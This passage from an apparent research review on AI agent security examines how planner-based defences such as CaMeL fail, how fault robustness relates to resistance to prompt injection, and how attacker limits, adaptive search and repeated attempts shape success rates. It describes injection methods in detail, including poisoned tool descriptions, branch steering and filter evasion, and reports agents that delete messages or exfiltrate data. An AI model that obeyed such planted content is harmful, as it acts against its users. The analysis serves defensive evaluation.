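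Nikolaou and colleagues automate this kind of analysis. Their software turns the plan into a finite model, with a state for each point in the program, and labels every tool call with the origins of its inputs. A *model checker*, which examines every path through such a model, then tests the plan against rules such as "no payment may go to a recipient whose details came from untrusted content". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to write a better plan before the agent calls any tools. A loop could create endlessly many paths, so the model lets each loop stop or continue at any point. The checker may therefore reject some safe plans, but the model still includes the unsafe paths.

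Testers can also use the list to decide where to concentrate. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairings of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite and found that in 97, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. Trying cleverer wording on those would mostly be wasted effort, so testers can focus on the other 47, where the planned actions could be enough for the attack to succeed.

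The planner can still make mistakes, but it reads only the user's request and the tools' descriptions. If attackers can't alter either, they can't affect how often the planner writes a bad plan. A search limited to natural requests is therefore a sound way to test the planner, even when attackers control every page the agent later reads.

### Wrong permissions and lost records

The travel agent's price-comparison tool breaks that condition if its operator is hostile, because the operator writes the description that the planner reads. Sakib and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash followed most of the injections they placed in tool descriptions. CaMeL treats descriptions as trusted, so a developer has to review them before relying on its protection.

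The software can also lose these records. In the normal setting that Choi and colleagues tested, 23.1% of their attacks succeeded, partly because of what they reported as a bug: the software dropped a value's record when the reader extracted that value from a tool's reply. They also point out that good rules are hard to write when agents have many tools and handle many kinds of data.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked and the program can send it to anyone, which reveals that the balance is high.

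Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote the planted instruction into its plan and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

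The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that a planner never reads the data. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0% with the remedy.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Most of CaMeL's failures in these experiments happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the conference email says that the venue has moved and gives a link to the new address, an ordinary agent can open the link, but a protected agent can do so only if its planner already wrote a branch for that case.

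The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie notice or login page may appear at any time. Foerster and colleagues had their planner prepare for such events in advance. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. About half the steps were fallbacks that a typical run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

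Some requests let whoever wrote the content decide what the agent does. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into the matching tool call. With the origin checks off, anyone who could change the file could direct the agent, and two attacks succeeded this way. A traveller who asks the agent to "do whatever the organisers' email says" creates the same problem. With such requests, the reachable actions include every tool the agent has.

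### What a false price can still do

Even with a perfect plan and accurate records, the travel agent can still be fooled by the ticket seller's false promise of a 90% refund. The user asked for the cheapest flight, so the plan is to compare prices and buy the lowest. The reader reports the refund offer correctly, the £100 ticket comes out at £10 after the refund, and the agent buys it without departing from the plan. The price's record shows that it came from the seller's website, but not whether the refund promise is true. An honest seller's price would have the same kind of record, so a rule that refused all such prices would prevent the agent from booking anything.

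Fake reviews work the same way when the plan is to choose the best-rated hotel. Foerster and colleagues call the general method *branch steering*, because the attacker uses false information to send the agent down a branch the planner wrote for another purpose. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

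They tried two defences: comparing what the reader reported with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm the report. They describe any such defence as probabilistic, and they designed attacks to exploit the weaknesses of both of these. Whether the travel agent resists a false price therefore still depends on how well its models judge what they read, and the developer has to test that judgement. An outdated fare from an honest airline's cache would reach the booking step in the same way.

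## Whether coping with ordinary faults predicts coping with attacks

An outdated fare and a deliberately false one can lead an agent to the same wrong booking. A developer could therefore hope that an agent that copes with stale data, outages and garbled replies will also resist content written to mislead it.

Coping with ordinary faults could predict coping with attacks in two ways. Agents that do better on fault tests might also do better on attack tests, so that developers could choose a model with one natural test suite. Or training an agent on ordinary work might also make it harder to attack. If neither is true, a good score on ordinary faults gives developers no reason to expect that an agent will withstand attacks.

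### Random noise and deliberate changes in image classifiers

Before they had agents to test, researchers used image classifiers to argue that coping with ordinary faults and coping with attacks are connected. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a small, deliberate change to the pixels, or after someone adds random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued from theory and experiment that both errors have the same cause. They expected progress on the two to go together, and recommended that anyone proposing a defence against deliberate changes also test it on ordinary image damage.

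A simplified case shows how the two could be linked. Treat an image made up of *n* numbers as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and suppose that a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Now add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number. If the noise causes an error a fraction *μ* of the time, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

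*d* = −*σ*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, *d* is about 2.3*σ*. The noise itself moves the image about *σ*√*n*, which is roughly 390*σ* for a picture of 150,000 numbers, but nearly all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs less than 1% of the distance.

In this model, fewer errors under noise do mean more safety from attack, but safety grows much more slowly than the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million, a 10,000-fold improvement, only about doubles the distance the attacker has to cover.

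The calculation also assumes that the attacker makes a small change to an input the system already handles well. A hotel owner who writes a listing can put any text in it, and a planted instruction differs from a typing error in kind as well as size. The claim about images is not a substitute for evidence about agents, and the experiments on agents described below do not test that claim.

### What fault tests for agents measure

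Gupta ran 1,280 trials with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking meetings and flights. Rewording the user's request, for instance by reordering its conditions or adding irrelevant detail, lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Timeouts alone did little harm (98.75% success), while rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls that come too often, did more (93.75%). Agents using the ReAct pattern recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also wrote a critique of each failed attempt recovered from 35 of 52. With only 20 tasks, the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

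Gupta chose the faults by hand. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, took theirs from 57,240 discussion threads in 1,774 open-source MCP projects. They built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults in the proportions in which developers had reported them. About 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing responses. Most of the faults were permanent, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back.

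Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks, on 25 tasks. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest difference. The choice of framework seemed to matter more, though they call the evidence for this suggestive.

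Neither benchmark includes an attacker, and Iannillo and colleagues explicitly exclude one. This affects which skills earn a good score. Retrying, for example, works against a timeout but not against a hostile tool. The program in the MCP study also corrupts content at random, by swapping characters or words or changing a value's type. Random swaps will almost never produce a readable instruction or a plausible fare that favours one seller.

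Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, came closer to an attack. They found common types of noise in logs of people using agents, including incomplete tool replies, factual errors and misleading content. A language model, *G*, then turned each clean input *x* into a noisy one, following a prompt *θ* that the researchers tuned to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent:

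maximise *damage*(*G*(*x*; *θ*)), subject to the task remaining solvable.

The types of noise are natural, but the search selects harmful examples of them. Requiring that the task be solvable excludes failures that no agent could avoid, like the crash caused by the swerving car.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Qwen3-Max with reasoning scored highest without noise, at 0.87, but its score fell to 0.56 when the tool replies contained noise. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61, and o3 from 0.70 to 0.57. They concluded that general reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not strongly correlated. An agent's score on a test without noise may therefore not predict how it copes with even ordinary faults.

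The benchmark still measures only damage to the user's task, so it cannot show how often an attacker would achieve a goal such as getting the agent to send money to a stranger. It also uses the same noise prompt for every agent. Wang and colleagues give o3 as an example of the reference agent, yet o3 kept a larger share of its clean score on τ²-bench than any other model. The noise evidently transferred well, but an attacker could tune it separately for each target.

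### Checking a false answer against another source

Of the skills that might carry over from ordinary faults to attacks, checking is the most promising. An agent that compares a fare with a second source could catch a stale price or a dishonest seller. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a fault test must meet to measure this skill.

Suppose an agent asks an airline's tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports success without changing it. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first but still tells the user that the flight has changed. A test that counts false statements gives both runs the same score, although only in the second run did the agent ignore evidence it had already seen.

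He and colleagues ran 1,191 trials with injected faults in a simulated shop and airline, using five models. In their main analysis of false success messages, agents relied on the message in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, the agent never saw the record that contradicted the message, and in 27 it saw the record too late. Only the remaining 17 runs support the claim that an agent disregarded evidence it already had.

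How often agents looked at the true record depended on the model and on small details of the test. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the record in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number in which they relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115. Some of an agent's apparent skill at handling faults can therefore come from the interface around it.

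In another set of runs, the researchers changed a traveller's return date to one before the outbound flight. The same reply still included the outbound date, so agents had the evidence to spot the error, but they accepted the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

As a check on their method, He and colleagues altered the second source so that it agreed with the false information. Agents then relied on false success messages in 56 of 56 runs, up from 47, and on false product details in 25 of 25, up from 22. The increases are small because most agents had already believed the false information, but no agent coped once the sources agreed. An ordinary fault usually leaves a correct record somewhere else. The operator of a hostile tool can falsify that record too, so an agent that passes a fault test by checking it may still fail under attack.

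### Success at the task and resistance to attack

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, compared how well models do their users' work with how easily attackers hijack them. They had language models build 28 simulated environments with 512 tools and write 87 long tasks. An attacking program found text fields that the agent would read during each task, and planted instructions there in six styles. The figures below are averages over the six styles:

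| Model | User's task completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.1% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at its users' tasks and the easiest to attack, while Qwen3-4B was the worst at its tasks and the hardest to attack. Mou and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. A model that can't finish its user's task will also often fail to finish the attacker's.

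The full table only weakly supports that pattern. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5, meaning that models better at the task tended to be easier to attack. With seven models, it would need to be about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and it drops to 0.2 without Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also better at the task and harder to attack than their predecessors. But one style of instruction, which the researchers call "reasoning criteria", worked better against the newer models. It succeeded 63.2% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

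The middle column shows task completion while the attacks were under way. Mou and colleagues injected no ordinary faults, so it doesn't measure fault tolerance. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of tasks with no attack present and 41.3% under one of the six attack styles, so the attacks caused part of its low score. The comparison is good evidence that a competent agent can be easy to hijack, but it doesn't show whether an agent that handles outages well is any safer.

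In the same study, the researchers trained two small models on successful runs from environments with no attacks. Both became better at their tasks, but they did not consistently become more secure. On the *ToolHazard* tests, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 22.5% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 25.1% to 29.9% for Qwen3-4B. On AgentDojo, neither model's rate changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

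The full training method added practice in environments that contained planted instructions. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 29.2% to 18.3% for the larger model and from 14.2% to 7.2% for the smaller one. It also helped both models complete more user tasks. Practice on ordinary work did not reliably improve resistance to attack in this experiment.

### Random damage to the model

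A fault can also occur inside the model, when a computer memory error changes one of its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studied such faults by flipping two bits in a randomly chosen weight before a run. The study included 6,814 runs, with and without faults, on three benchmarks. It tests whether accidental damage to the model weakens an agent's resistance to planted instructions. It does not test how agents handle bad data, because the faults are not in the environment.

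On average, introducing a fault barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Rubey and colleagues compared only runs in which the agent read the planted instruction and completed the user's task both with and without the fault, so that an agent the fault had left unable to act would not count as secure. With the fault, the attack success rate on AgentDojo went from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite4.1-30B.

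The average hid at least one dangerous fault. The researchers picked a fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey a planted instruction, and ran the damaged model on all of their AgentDojo cases. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the suite based on Slack. The model's success at user tasks also rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to withdraw it.

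Rubey and colleagues chose this fault because of the harm it had done, so we can infer little from it about how common such faults are. Their frequency would not matter to an attacker who could choose which bits to flip.

### Detecting mistakes during an attack

Developers also use ordinary mistakes to build monitors. One kind, a *probe*, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal values and estimates whether its next action is wrong. If probes trained on ordinary mistakes also work under attack, developers could train them without collecting any examples of attacks.

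Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this on AgentDojo. They trained probes only on runs without attacks, then tested them on different tasks, both without attacks and under three kinds of attack. The scores below give the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong step as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5.

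| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.695 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.642 | 0.702 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.642 | 0.731 |
| System override | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.431 |

The probes were mediocre even before the attacks, and prompt injection and tool poisoning barely changed their scores. System override lowered the score for all three models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell below 0.5, so the probe tended to rate correct steps as riskier than wrong ones. Bhandari and Lingthep do not know why.

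A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the words of its tool call, held up better than the probe. It needs no training and scored between 0.711 and 0.819 in every condition. The difference between the two was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. The researchers did not test whether the probe's decline from normal conditions to attack was statistically significant.

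The stable scores under prompt injection are also weaker evidence of carry-over than they appear. Bhandari and Lingthep count a step as wrong if it departs from the benchmark's reference solution for any reason. An agent under attack still makes ordinary mistakes, such as entering the wrong date. The probe may be catching these mistakes and missing the steps that serve the attacker, and a developer cannot tell whether this is happening from a single score that covers both.

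### Harmful behaviour with no attacker

Attack tests alone may not be enough, even if fault tests are a poor guide to attacks. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) give reasons to doubt that an agent able to withstand attacks can also withstand ordinary faults. They studied agents modelled on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users customise with text files describing its personality, memory and regular chores. Users can also install *skills*, which are files that explain how to use a service.

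For each skill, the researchers chose harmful actions and searched for a customisation that would make the agent carry them out. A language model proposed changes to the files, ran the agent with simulated tools, and built on the versions that came closest to succeeding. The researchers instructed the model not to use direct requests for the harmful action or manipulative tricks such as hidden commands. This naturalness constraint is written in English, much like the one in abstractive red-teaming, but it applies to an agent's settings instead of a user's messages.

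The method tried up to 125 versions per search and got an agent running Gemma 4 to carry out 39.2% of 1,590 harmful actions. Of the 473 popular skills tested, 75.1% had at least one customisation that led to harm. In one case, a principle of "Digital Hygiene" and a regular clean-up chore led the agent to delete Slack messages in bulk. In another, an instruction to watch for signs of extreme weather led it to issue made-up warnings.

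These percentages are the share of actions for which a search found at least one harmful customisation, not the rate of failure among real users. Roger's question about how many alternatives the search could choose from applies here too. A separate model rated 91.8% of the successful customisations as benign, but its ratings can be too lenient. The files behind the Slack deletions also discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation.

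Nöther and colleagues also tried planted instructions on 100 of the skills. These produced 7.8% of the harmful actions, compared with 38.2% for the customisation search. They conclude that a badly configured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack. That conclusion is too strong, because the customisation search learned from up to 125 attempts, and they describe no similar search for the planted instructions. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent can resist more than 90% of simple planted instructions and still do serious harm when nobody is attacking it.

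### The missing comparison

The evidence suggests that a skill for handling faults carries over to attacks when the attack puts the agent in the same position as the fault would. Comparing a claim with an independent source should help against a dishonest seller as well as a stale cache, and the models in Schlichtkrull's study rejected far more misleading documents when they had a fact-check and a warning about the source. Retrying a failed call or repairing a garbled reply does not help against a well-formed reply from a hostile tool. Neither checking claims nor recovering from failed calls teaches an agent to ignore an instruction that it has read correctly.

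None of these studies measures the relationship directly, because none gives the same agents the same tasks with both environmental faults and attacks. Published figures allow only a crude substitute. Three models, or close versions of them, appear in both *AgentNoiseBench* and *ToolHazard*:

| Model | Share of clean score kept under tool noise (τ²-bench) | Attack success rate (*ToolHazard*) |
|---|---|---|
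| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 47.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 coped best with noise and worst with attacks, but three models on unrelated tasks are far too few to establish a pattern.

A proper comparison could use matched cases. The travel agent would see the same wrong fare twice, once from an outdated cache with correct fares available elsewhere, and once from a seller who had also planted supporting evidence. Other cases would pair a garbled hotel page with one containing an attacker's instruction. Each agent would also do the task with no interference, so researchers could separate robustness from general ability. With 24 models, as in *AgentNoiseBench*, a rank correlation of about 0.41 between coping with faults and coping with attacks would be unlikely to arise by chance.

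The researchers would also have to record whether each agent encountered the fault or the attack. In 55 of the 450 runs in which Iannillo and colleagues switched on their faults, no fault reached the agent. In 17 of those 55 runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. An agent that answers from memory will look robust to both outages and planted instructions, so a few such agents could make the two kinds of robustness look strongly correlated even though their runs tested neither.

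## What limits a real attacker

A developer who tests an agent under attack has to decide how strong the attacker should be. They can't use likelihood to decide this, and an attacker with no limits may defeat every agent. Real attackers face limits. Someone may inspect what they write, they can reach only certain channels, they may know little about the agent, and they have limited time and money. The developer could use any of these limits instead of likelihood to bound the search for attacks, but if they misjudge one, they will either count attacks that nobody could carry out or miss attacks that people will carry out.

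### How ordinary an attack must look

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers of machine-learning systems by how freely they can choose what the system receives. They described five levels:

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter an existing input so slightly that no person could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter an existing input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
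| Non-suspicious input | Create any input that a person would take for a real one | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Create any input that carries a required message or function | Spam, which must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Create any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

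When Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker an ordinary input and allowed only a small change to it. This rule is closest to the first level, which requires the change to be indistinguishable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service with that requirement and "were unable to find a compelling example", though they didn't claim that none could exist. They noted that subtlety is usually helpful to attackers rather than necessary. A subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it, but an attacker who can't manage one can still try an obvious one.

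Their examples also show that the attacker's limits depend on who is watching. Unlike the guards beside the camera, people who watch a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a badly cropped picture.

Often no person sees the text an agent reads. A price-comparison tool's reply goes straight to the agent, and human visitors could not see 87% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. In these channels the attacker has about as much freedom as a spammer. The text has to convey what the agent should do or believe, but it can otherwise look as strange as the attacker likes.

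A hotel review has to pass as real if a moderator reads it before publication, and so does an email that the user opens before the agent does. This is the non-suspicious level. Even here, a naturalness constraint would be too strict. A moderator rejects reviews that look wrong but, as with Roger's millisecond timestamps, may have no way to tell that the writer drafted thousands of ordinary-looking reviews and posted the one that misleads the agent most often.

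Software can now write readable attacks easily. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated methods on 80 AgentDojo cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. One method chooses individual tokens using the model's internal values and produces mostly gibberish. The other has a language model write and revise ordinary sentences. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the readable attacks succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the gibberish in 23.0%. Requiring readable text would have excluded only the weaker method, although a moderator would reject some of the readable attacks.

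Sometimes a filter, rather than a person, inspects the content. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, tested PIGuard, a program that scans tool replies for planted instructions, on 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded in 3 cases, while an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 200 times per case succeeded in 32. A filter therefore restricts an attacker far less once the attacker can practise against it. It can still be worth running where attackers have little to gain from evading it. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about malware detectors, which companies often use in such settings. Many of the pranks and anti-scraping notices on the web probably also come from people with little to gain from evading a filter.

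An attack may also have to go unnoticed after it has worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In nearly every scenario, the agent had to take a harmful action and then give the user a final reply with no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the rules in only about half of those attempts, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the rules about a quarter of the time.

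Whether a test should require concealment depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants a weakness in a company's code needs it to stay unnoticed for months, but a thief who needs only one bank transfer may not care if the user finds out a minute later. The competition's rules leave out half or more of the attacks that would have worked for the thief.

### Where an attacker can write

Limits on access are easier to state exactly. The competition let each attacker control only one fixed field in one source, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code repository. The rest of the scenario stayed as the organisers had written it.

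A length limit does not by itself make a text field, such as a review box, safe. The token-choosing method that Hofer and colleagues tested could add only 30 tokens around the attacker's goal, but it still succeeded in nearly a quarter of trials against Qwen3-4B.

It matters whether the attacker adds to genuine content or replaces it. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a defence that compares each of the agent's actions with a plan based on the user's request, and passes doubtful actions to a language model for a decision. Of 320 attacks, 19 succeeded. In all 19, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced the source's entire content. The defence had no genuine instructions to compare with the attacker's, and Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have been able to tell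 which instructions were real.

Two attackers who each control one channel can differ in whether they leave the travel agent with other evidence. A reviewer can add a paragraph to a hotel's page, but the hotel's own description remains there. Someone who has taken over the conference organisers' email account can replace the agent's only source for the venue's address.

Test sets don't always include the more dangerous kind of access. He et al. excluded 62 of 944 AgentDojo cases, in which either the user hands a decision over entirely to content that the attacker can change or the attacker wants only a misleading answer. The exclusion is reasonable for their defence, which separates what the user wanted from the instructions in the content, but it means their results don't cover the situation behind all of SIEVE's failures.

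### What an attacker knows

An attacker may lack three kinds of knowledge: the user's task, the model and the defence.

Attackers who didn't know the agent's task were at little disadvantage in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues. The researchers searched for texts tailored to one task and for general texts meant to work on many. Against GPT-5, the tailored texts succeeded in 4.5% of trials and the general ones in 4.7%. The general texts also worked at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. However, the general texts failed completely on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the search. An attacker targeting GPT-5 therefore needed to practise on the right type of task, even without knowing the exact request. A hotel owner would know which type to practise on, because visiting agents are there to compare and book hotels.

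Keeping a model's internal values secret gave little protection. The attack method that used those values did worse than the one that used only the model's replies, and the first method did about as well when the researchers replaced its calculations with random choices. Being unable to query the target model was a larger obstacle. Attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

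That obstacle is much lower for an attacker who has practised on a stronger model. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of its successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. Participants may have adapted successful attacks from one model to the next, which would inflate these figures. However, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that attacks also carried over between models in an earlier, larger competition, at rates of 15% to 50% depending on the model. A company that keeps its agent private can still be vulnerable to attacks that someone developed on a public one.

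To test how much knowing a defence helps an attacker, Liang and colleagues gave a language model the user's task, SIEVE's scoring rules and a record of how SIEVE had handled each original attack, then let it rewrite each attack once. Successful attacks rose from 19 (5.94%) to 24 (7.5%). For the most successful type of attack, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. The model had almost all the relevant information but got no feedback on whether a rewrite had worked, so the small increase is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can keep trying would do.

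He and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. Their "realistic" attacker knows nothing about the agent, the defence or the user's task, and never sees a run. Their "adaptive" attacker knows all of these and watches every run, which they consider unlikely outside a laboratory. Many real attackers will fall in between. A hotel owner can practise on the same travel agent that guests use, but can't read a guest's request or the defence's internal signals. Tests of a publicly sold agent should allow the attacker at least this kind of practice.

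### What repeated attempts add

As with rare failures in a large deployment, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can therefore be likely to work for an attacker who keeps trying.

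Real attempts are not independent, partly because some cases are harder than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time on 2 of every 100 booking tasks and never on the other 98. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has broken only 2% of the tasks, instead of the 63% expected if attempts were independent.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed. If each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and what the attacker learns from them raises the chance to 5% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success across all 100 is 95%.

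Published results on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models fall below the formula. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
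|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios resist almost every attack while others break quickly. An attacker who must break one particular target therefore gains less from persistence than the formula implies. An attacker who can choose among many targets should look for an easier one after a few failures.

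An attack that works on one target can also work on others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one participant submitted a set of nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. Across the whole competition, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of working attacks when the competition ended.

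### How the size of the budget changes the result

Attackers can also revise their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that these adaptive attacks easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

He et al. confirmed this for several defences, using an attack program adapted from that work. Their own defence, AttriGuard, reruns each of the agent's steps with the commanding tone removed from the outside content, and blocks any action the agent doesn't repeat in the rerun. The attack program had up to 200 full attempts at each of 61 cases and received feedback from the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, two other defences that had stopped every fixed attack in these cases failed in 30% and 82% of them. AttriGuard failed in 6.6% of cases on the same model and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B.

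Allowing 500 attempts on Gemini raised the higher of those two rates from 82% to 90% but left AttriGuard's at 6.6%. The unchanged rate is good evidence that more of the same search would have added little against AttriGuard, but weaker evidence about other attackers, because a different kind of search might succeed where this one failed. The rate is also based on only 4 successes in 61 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 16%. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard had the same mild aim of making the agent open a certain website, which it might have done anyway to help the user.

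Success rates also depend on what the tester counts. In its article on prompt injection defences, Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reports the share of attempts that succeed. If exactly one attempt succeeded in each environment, the reported rate would be 1%, even though the attacker had succeeded in every environment.

The figures of 7.5% for SIEVE, 6.6% for AttriGuard and 4.7% for GPT-5 measure different things, so they do not show roughly equal levels of safety. The SIEVE figure is a share of attacks after one informed rewrite. The AttriGuard figure is a share of cases after 200 attempts with feedback. The GPT-5 figure is a share of single trials with no added defence, and the same attacks broke 30% of the task pairs at least once.

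### What developers publish

Developers have begun to report how attackers' success grows with effort. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Schneier and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* both report the card's injection test results. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 20.0% and 43.9% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt against Sol, the most resistant of these three, was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

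In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and they are not a random sample of what attackers will try next year. These results are consistent with Schneier's view that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that there is real progress on specific cases.

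A model's vulnerability to attack can differ greatly between uses, so a single figure can be misleading. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer building an agent to book travel through websites would learn almost nothing from the coding result.

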